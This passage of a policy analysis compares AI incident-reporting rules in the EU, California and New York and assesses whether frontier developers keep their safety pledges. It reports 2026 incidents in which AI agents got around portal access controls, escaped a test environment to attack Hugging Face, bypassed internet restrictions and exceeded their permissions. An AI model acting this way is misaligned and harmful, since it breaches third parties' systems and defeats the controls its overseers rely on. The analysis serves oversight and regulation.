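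A study in California comes closer to isolating the effect of one function, inspection. The state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 18 per cent. Because the agency chose at random, it can't have produced this result by picking workplaces that were already improving.

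Levine, Toffel and Johnson also found no evidence that inspection made companies more likely to go out of business. That answers a common worry about the cost of regulation, but it is about whether companies survive, not whether the inspection regime does.

The California inspections also covered hundreds of workplaces, where hazards were well understood and injuries were frequent enough to compare. AI has only a few frontier developers, and the worst accidents may be very rare. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and that a good regime would halve it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for twenty years would then be about 82 per cent without the regime and 90 per cent with it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be very little evidence that the regime worked.

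Other industries in which disasters are rare measure safety by counting smaller failures that could lead to large ones. Nuclear operators, including INPO members, track unplanned reactor shutdowns. AI developers might similarly count the times a model evades its safeguards, or the attempts to steal its weights. Such counts are useful only if the smaller failures share causes with the disasters, and a count may fall only because companies have stopped reporting.

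## Whether a function can be turned into a precise duty: the case of incident reporting

Counting small failures works only if someone reports them. Incident reporting is one of the few functions that appear in the UN list, the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws, so it is a good test of the fourth view. Its function is learning of dangerous events in time to respond. California's legislature says in its findings, which AGORA reproduces, that prompt reports keep public authorities informed of ongoing and emerging risks. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* give the same reason in almost the same words. If a function could settle who must do what, rules with the same function should impose much the same duty.

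### Seven decisions

Before a developer can comply with a reporting rule, someone has to decide:

1. what counts as an incident;
2. who must report it;
3. who receives the report;
4. when the clock starts;
5. how long it runs;
6. what becomes public;
7. what happens if nobody reports.

The function helps with some of these. "In time to respond" rules out relying on a yearly report, and it rules out a recipient who can neither act nor alert anyone who can. But it leaves open how bad an event must be to require a report. If the threshold is low, officials may miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and if it is high, they hear only about disasters. The deadline involves a similar choice, because a report written on the first day is likely to be wrong about something, while one written after a full investigation may come too late to help.

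California's legislators changed some details of the reporting duty while writing SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an early version in which developers would have reported to the attorney general, and in which a catastrophic risk meant more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In a later version, developers would report to the state's emergency office and the threshold was 50 deaths. Both versions set a 15-day deadline. The function of incident reporting gives some reason to prefer the emergency office, since an attorney general is better placed to punish a company than to limit the damage, but no reason to prefer a threshold of 50 deaths to one of 100.

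Regimes can even differ on what kinds of incidents must be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, covers harm that AI systems cause but not attacks in which outsiders compromise the systems. The EU and both states include some of these attacks.

### Three sets of rules

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for developers that sign the Code. The Commission published a form for the reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. California's rule is now part of the state's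 business code, and Counsel Stack's copy of the section has the same deadlines as the California act. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A "serious incident", in which a model directly or indirectly leads to (a) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights, (c) a death, or (d) serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | A "critical safety incident", meaning (a) unauthorised access to, or changing or copying of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury, (b) harm from a catastrophic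 risk that has come about, (c) loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, or (d) a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same four kinds as California |
| Who reports | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
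| To whom | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| When the clock starts | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, including involvement it reasonably suspects | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
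| Deadline | (a) 2 days, (b) 5 days, (c) 10 days, (d) 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Later reports | Every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that | Optional | Optional, though the office can make further rules |
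| What becomes public | Nothing automatically | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
| Failure to report | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

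### Which differences matter

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline, though lawyers' summaries tend to compare New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights on a Monday. A signatory of the EU code that learns of the theft the same day has until Saturday to report it. In California and New York, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then, the thief may have removed the model's safeguards and passed it on.

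California's legislature could have written this differently. The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which also counts a theft of weights that results in damage to property. New York's legislature started with a broader definition too. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the bill it passed in 2025 also covered an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under that wording, a developer would have had to report some near misses. The final version keeps only one kind of near miss, deception by a model, and attaches four conditions to it.

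The EU's position is less clear than its code suggests. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's does not. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the Act doesn't define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. A developer that refused to sign the code could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a break-in that harmed nobody.

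When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, but the act doesn't say whether a strong suspicion counts as discovery. A company might argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York avoids this problem by starting the period once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The EU code's reporting duty also covers harm that a model "is reasonably suspected to have caused", in the words of ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

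Short deadlines are also easier to meet if the first report doesn't have to be complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what EU signatories must eventually provide, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the corrective steps and a root-cause analysis. A good root-cause analysis takes more than two days, so the code provides for updates and a final report. California and New York let a developer amend its first report but don't require it to.

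None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. European data protection law, by contrast, requires a company that loses personal data to tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high, and normally to notify a regulator within 72 hours. In New York and California, an office may pass a developer's report to other parts of government but doesn't have to. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. In that case New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's act doesn't provide for this, so its emergency office might not hear of an incident.

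Secrecy is harder to judge. A company will probably write more frankly if rivals and journalists can't read its report. The EU code's recitals also say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data protection law, where notifying a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, and leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. But if other developers learn of a failure only from an anonymised yearly summary, they may repeat it in the meantime. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether a company has filed a report.

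Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under either clause.

### Two events of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending ran into access controls on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It got around them, accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent accessed patients' data. OpenAI learned of the access in August, in the middle of the month according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's account.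 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, about the access on 10 September.

In the other event, the victim was the first to disclose the attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out.

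Suppose that all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered both events, and that "mid-August" means 15 August. The deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Australian portal, clock starting 15 August | Hugging Face, clock starting 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 18 August | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 20 August | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 30 August | 4 August |

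The portal email came after all three deadlines. Even if OpenAI had discovered the access as late as 31 August, the deadline would have been 3 September in New York and 5 September in the EU. California allows more time, and notice on 10 September would have met its deadline if OpenAI had first learned of the access on 26 August or later.

A report under any of these rules, however, would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, so OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without informing Australia.

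In the Hugging Face case, the finding of 20 July was that OpenAI's agents had "likely" carried out the attack. That would have been enough to start the reporting deadline in New York and under the EU code. In California, a company could try to argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, but a public statement doesn't replace a report to the right office.

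### Where the rules would not have applied

California's rule would probably not have covered the portal incident. SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer in January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). But nobody took the model's weights or was killed or injured, and the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The remaining ground is deception, but the act covers a model that deceives its own developer, and according to public accounts the agent got past the portal's controls. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting period would not have started even if its act had been in force.

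The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Asianet Newsable reports that the agents had escaped a testing environment, which is one of the developer's controls. Whether they used deception to escape is a question of fact. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation. OpenAI might have argued that it designed the evaluation to elicit this sort of conduct, and a regulator might have replied that a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether agents will deceive the company running it. They could also have disagreed about whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's 2025 wording, which refers to "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, would have covered the attack more easily.

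The EU code lists cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face attack probably qualifies as a reportable incident. The portal breach is less certain to qualify, because a breach must be "serious" and the files held no patient records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the system as a research model. That would not have exempted it under American law, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover unreleased models. The EU's duties depend on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model it never meant to sell there. Timing would also have affected enforcement, because the five-day deadline for the Hugging Face attack would have passed a week before the Commission gained its power to fine, and the deadline for the portal breach nearly three weeks after.

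So the rule with the broadest definition of an incident might not have covered the model, and the other two, which would have covered the model if it was large enough, probably did not cover the portal breach.

### Detecting and reporting

The email reached Services Australia 84 days after the agent entered the portal. If OpenAI found the access on 15 August, 58 of those days passed before the company knew, and 26 afterwards. A rule requiring notice within an hour of discovery would have removed only the last 26 days. New York's deadline would have shortened the delay by 23 days, the EU code's by 21 and California's by 11, provided that the regulator told Australia at once.

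According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. The EU's practice of accepting a short first report and updates later would have addressed the wait for a full report, but not the first 58 days.

The recipients also lost some time. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia informed the national cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra. Laws in California and New York require each state to set up a reporting channel and review what developers send. This is better than a general inbox, but neither law gives officials a deadline for reading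 a report.

Victims can sometimes detect incidents themselves. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Australia did not notice the breach of its portal, and the government's inquiry will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found that breach during a review of past activity, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed the attack on its own systems, Australia might have learned of its breach much later.

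California and New York require a large developer's safety framework to cover how it identifies critical safety incidents, and require the developer to follow that framework. The developer therefore decides how hard to look, and need only look for events that meet the narrow definition. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also explains in its recitals that developers need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is scattered and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. But watching the news wouldn't have revealed the portal breach, because no newspaper knew about it and someone had to read the agent's own logs to find it.

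A law can create a duty to detect incidents by changing when the reporting deadline starts to run. American rules on health records treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the first day it knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. If reasonable diligence would have revealed the portal access within a week, by 25 June, a similar rule would have put New York's deadline at 28 June and California's at 10 July, assuming the laws covered the event. But regulators and courts would have to decide what diligence means for AI agents, and developers have had little time to establish good practice.

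A more exact rule would require developers to record everything their agents do on other people's systems, keep the records for a fixed period and check them within a set number of days. That could be intrusive when millions of customers use agents for private business. It is easier to justify for a company's own tests, such as the internal evaluation that OpenAI said led to the portal access. A legislature could start by applying the rule only to those tests.

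A duty to report is worth having even without a duty to detect. It would have shortened Australia's wait by a few weeks, and it covers companies that know about an incident and would rather stay silent. But if the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that doesn't look for incidents never faces one, so strict reporting rules alone give companies more reason not to look. Under a duty to detect alone, a company could find every incident and tell nobody. Legislators therefore need both duties, and they should not introduce the duty to report long before the duty to detect.

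The function of incident reporting determines part of the duty. Someone has to notice the event, and someone able to act has to hear of it while acting can still help. Legislators chose the 15 days, the 50 casualties, the office and the size of the fine, and they could have chosen otherwise without misunderstanding the function. New York's 72 hours and the EU's five days are both defensible, for example, and the function gives no reason to prefer either. To that extent the fourth view is right. But the function can still show that a particular rule is bad. If stolen weights become reportable only once somebody is hurt, the rule can't alert anyone to the theft in time to respond.

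## Whether developers perform the functions they are given

Several groups have tried to measure whether developers do what they promised, or what a careful company would do, but they have had to rely mainly on what the companies publish. This evidence is limited because a company can test its models thoroughly and say little about it, or publish an impressive policy and neglect it. Events in 2026 revealed more about actual conduct, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI.

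### What the scores measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A score of zero on an indicator meant only that they had found no adequate documentation, so a company that did the work without describing it got no credit. Several companies received full marks for watermarking sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

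In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed what developers promised, not whether they did it. Working at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, they compared twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies but only records which elements each policy contains. METR proposed such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success.

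The broadest and most recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Each panellist decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades depend heavily on judgement.

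| Study | Who scored | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four university researchers | Companies' own publications, to December 2024 | 13.3% (Apple) to 83.3% (OpenAI), with a mean of 53.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI staff | The text of twelve safety frameworks | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18% |
| METR | METR staff | The text of twelve safety frameworks, to December 2025 | No scores, only counts of policies with each element |
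| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts | Public material and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | 0.33, an F (Mistral), to 2.66, a C+ (Anthropic), where 4.0 is an A |

Anthropic scored 80 per cent on the White House commitments but 34 per cent on its safety framework. Both results can be right, because a company can document that it kept most of a set of vague promises and still have a framework that falls far short of aviation's standards.

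The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is the easiest promise to check. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but by late 2025 only twelve of the twenty had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight as having broken their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six with no framework, and notes separately that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, were among the six. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

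### Assessing risk

The leading developers assess risk. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment, and put OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and the other four companies failed. In the study of the White House commitments, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments mention.

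Testing protects people only if a bad result changes what the company does. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without any measurable criteria, so a developer could run every test and still be unsure whether the model had failed. Most of the frameworks also had almost nothing on how the company would find dangers outside existing categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

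Developers can also test too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, because the failure arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But shortly before the attack, the Future of Life Institute's panel had made a similar point, recommending that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely.

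### Disclosing results

Companies disclose some things much more readily than others. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

The companies disclosed least about how they protected model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent, according to the abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But for every security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have revealed more without much danger.

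The Future of Life Institute's grades show a similar contrast. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, but no company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety", which includes having a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable systems.

The most serious claim about disclosure comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the allegation, and the incidents may have varied greatly in seriousness. Even if the allegation is true, OpenAI might still have complied with SB 53's reporting rule, which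 covers few incidents that cause no injury.

OpenAI did report in detail on the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face had already made that incident public.

### Admitting outside checks

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work within the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies have since signed agreements, but on different terms.

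Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

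METR is more independent. It accepts no payment for assessing risk, although companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

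Other evaluators have a narrower scope or less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible during negotiations.

OpenAI announced its agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations:

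- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a test of its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on the company's premises.
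- **Goodfire** is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Some of the access is extensive. METR can sample versions of a model from partway through training and set its own priorities within the run it is examining. But each organisation has a defined task, and the rules on talking to staff are strict. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who can't talk freely to staff or read their messages may never learn which questions to ask.

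Apollo Research's reports also can't include what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the evaluators' work as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

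Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators in any case. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make its remaining employees hesitate to speak to evaluators.

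Anthropic has therefore kept its promise for one evaluator, and OpenAI has only partly kept its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI. He welcomes its choice of evaluators but concludes that they have less access than Altman pledged. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the less demanding White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

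### Promises to stop

Stopping development or deployment is the hardest function to leave to a developer, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and outsiders may never know that it should have paused. At the AI Seoul Summit, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

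Many of these conditions were loose. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group. As long as they have that power, the people under the most commercial pressure can overrule the company's safety advisers.

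METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* shows several later revisions, up to version 3.4.

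The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

A reasonable argument for conditional pledges is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world may end up with the careless company's model and be no safer. But each company can make this argument about the others, and then nobody stops. A pledge that depends on having a clear lead also stops applying when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

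### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

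On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within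 its permissions in internal tests.

The companies made all of these decisions themselves, and they also judged when it was safe to start again. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which an outsider cannot check.

Outsiders can easily see that a product has not appeared, but hardly any can see whether a company has stopped training a particular model. Neither company had yet announced that embedded evaluators had started work, so public knowledge of the training pauses rests on the companies' own accounts. The companies had little obvious reason to invent a costly pause, but they could have exaggerated a small one.

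These events also show that a developer's written pledges are a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic stopped some of its training under a policy that committed it to less than the previous one. OpenAI's decision to shelve a release is the most impressive case, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But it did so after a summer of damaging incidents, and in the same month that California announced an investigation.

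### Enforcement so far

As of late November 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced any fines for developers of general-purpose models. California's case against OpenAI is the main action by an American state over the safety of a frontier developer's work.

Bonta sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of seeking penalties under SB 53. He alleged that OpenAI had ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's own monitoring was inadequate.

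The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement instead, for example, might produce a much larger sum. The other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over harm to users of its chatbot.

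Courts can also turn voluntary standards into something closer to duties. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American judges deciding whether a company was negligent ask what would have been reasonable, not only what was common. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that skipped a cheap and well-known test might lose a similar case even if its rivals skipped it too. This gives companies some reason to act before any AI law requires it, but courts usually consider negligence only after someone has been harmed.

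### Two readings of the record

On one reading, developers can perform safety functions without being compelled to. They wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic gave METR extensive access without a legal duty to. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Other developers have therefore already promised to do much of what a weak framework omits.

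On a less flattering reading, developers perform these functions only after harm, and on their own terms. Until the summer of 2026, four leading companies were weakening their promises to pause. The training pauses and the pledge to admit evaluators came only after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies then chose their own evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could see and publish.

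The seven companies that first signed the White House commitments scored 69 per cent on average, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed little about what those companies did. The scores therefore support the view that some companies act voluntarily, but not the view that a regime can rely on pledges to bring the rest up to their level.

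The public record is also biased towards cases where developers acted only after harm. A pause after an attack makes the news, but when a company notices a danger early and quietly stops a training run, there is no incident to report. Developers may therefore have acted before harm more often than outsiders know. They could correct this bias by publishing the cases where they acted early, with enough detail for an evaluator to confirm them.

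For now, the first reading is more convincing for testing and basic disclosure, but only at the leading companies. The second better fits stopping and outside checks. The shelved release is a partial exception, but one decision made under intense scrutiny is weak evidence of what a company would do without that scrutiny.

Better evidence would be a case in which a company paused development because a model had crossed a published threshold, before anyone outside the company was harmed and while a rival continued. An evaluator with access to the company's records would have to confirm the dates. Several such cases would strongly support the first reading. Evidence for the second would be a finding that models had crossed thresholds and the company had continued development until an incident became public.

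The end of the embedded assessments will be another test. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI lasts four months, so it should finish around March 2027, when public attention may have moved on. If OpenAI publishes unwelcome findings without resisting, acts on them and invites the evaluators back with broader access, it will be harder to argue that the company let them in only to get through a difficult autumn.

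The New York and Illinois laws will also allow a comparison once they take effect. Researchers could check whether companies report more incidents or revise lenient thresholds only when they face penalties. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while more demanding bills failed. Compliance with these laws would therefore not show that companies needed them or would obey stricter ones.

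California's lawsuit may produce the most direct evidence. If it reaches discovery, the documents each side must hand over could show what warnings OpenAI had before July, who saw them and whether anyone proposed stopping.
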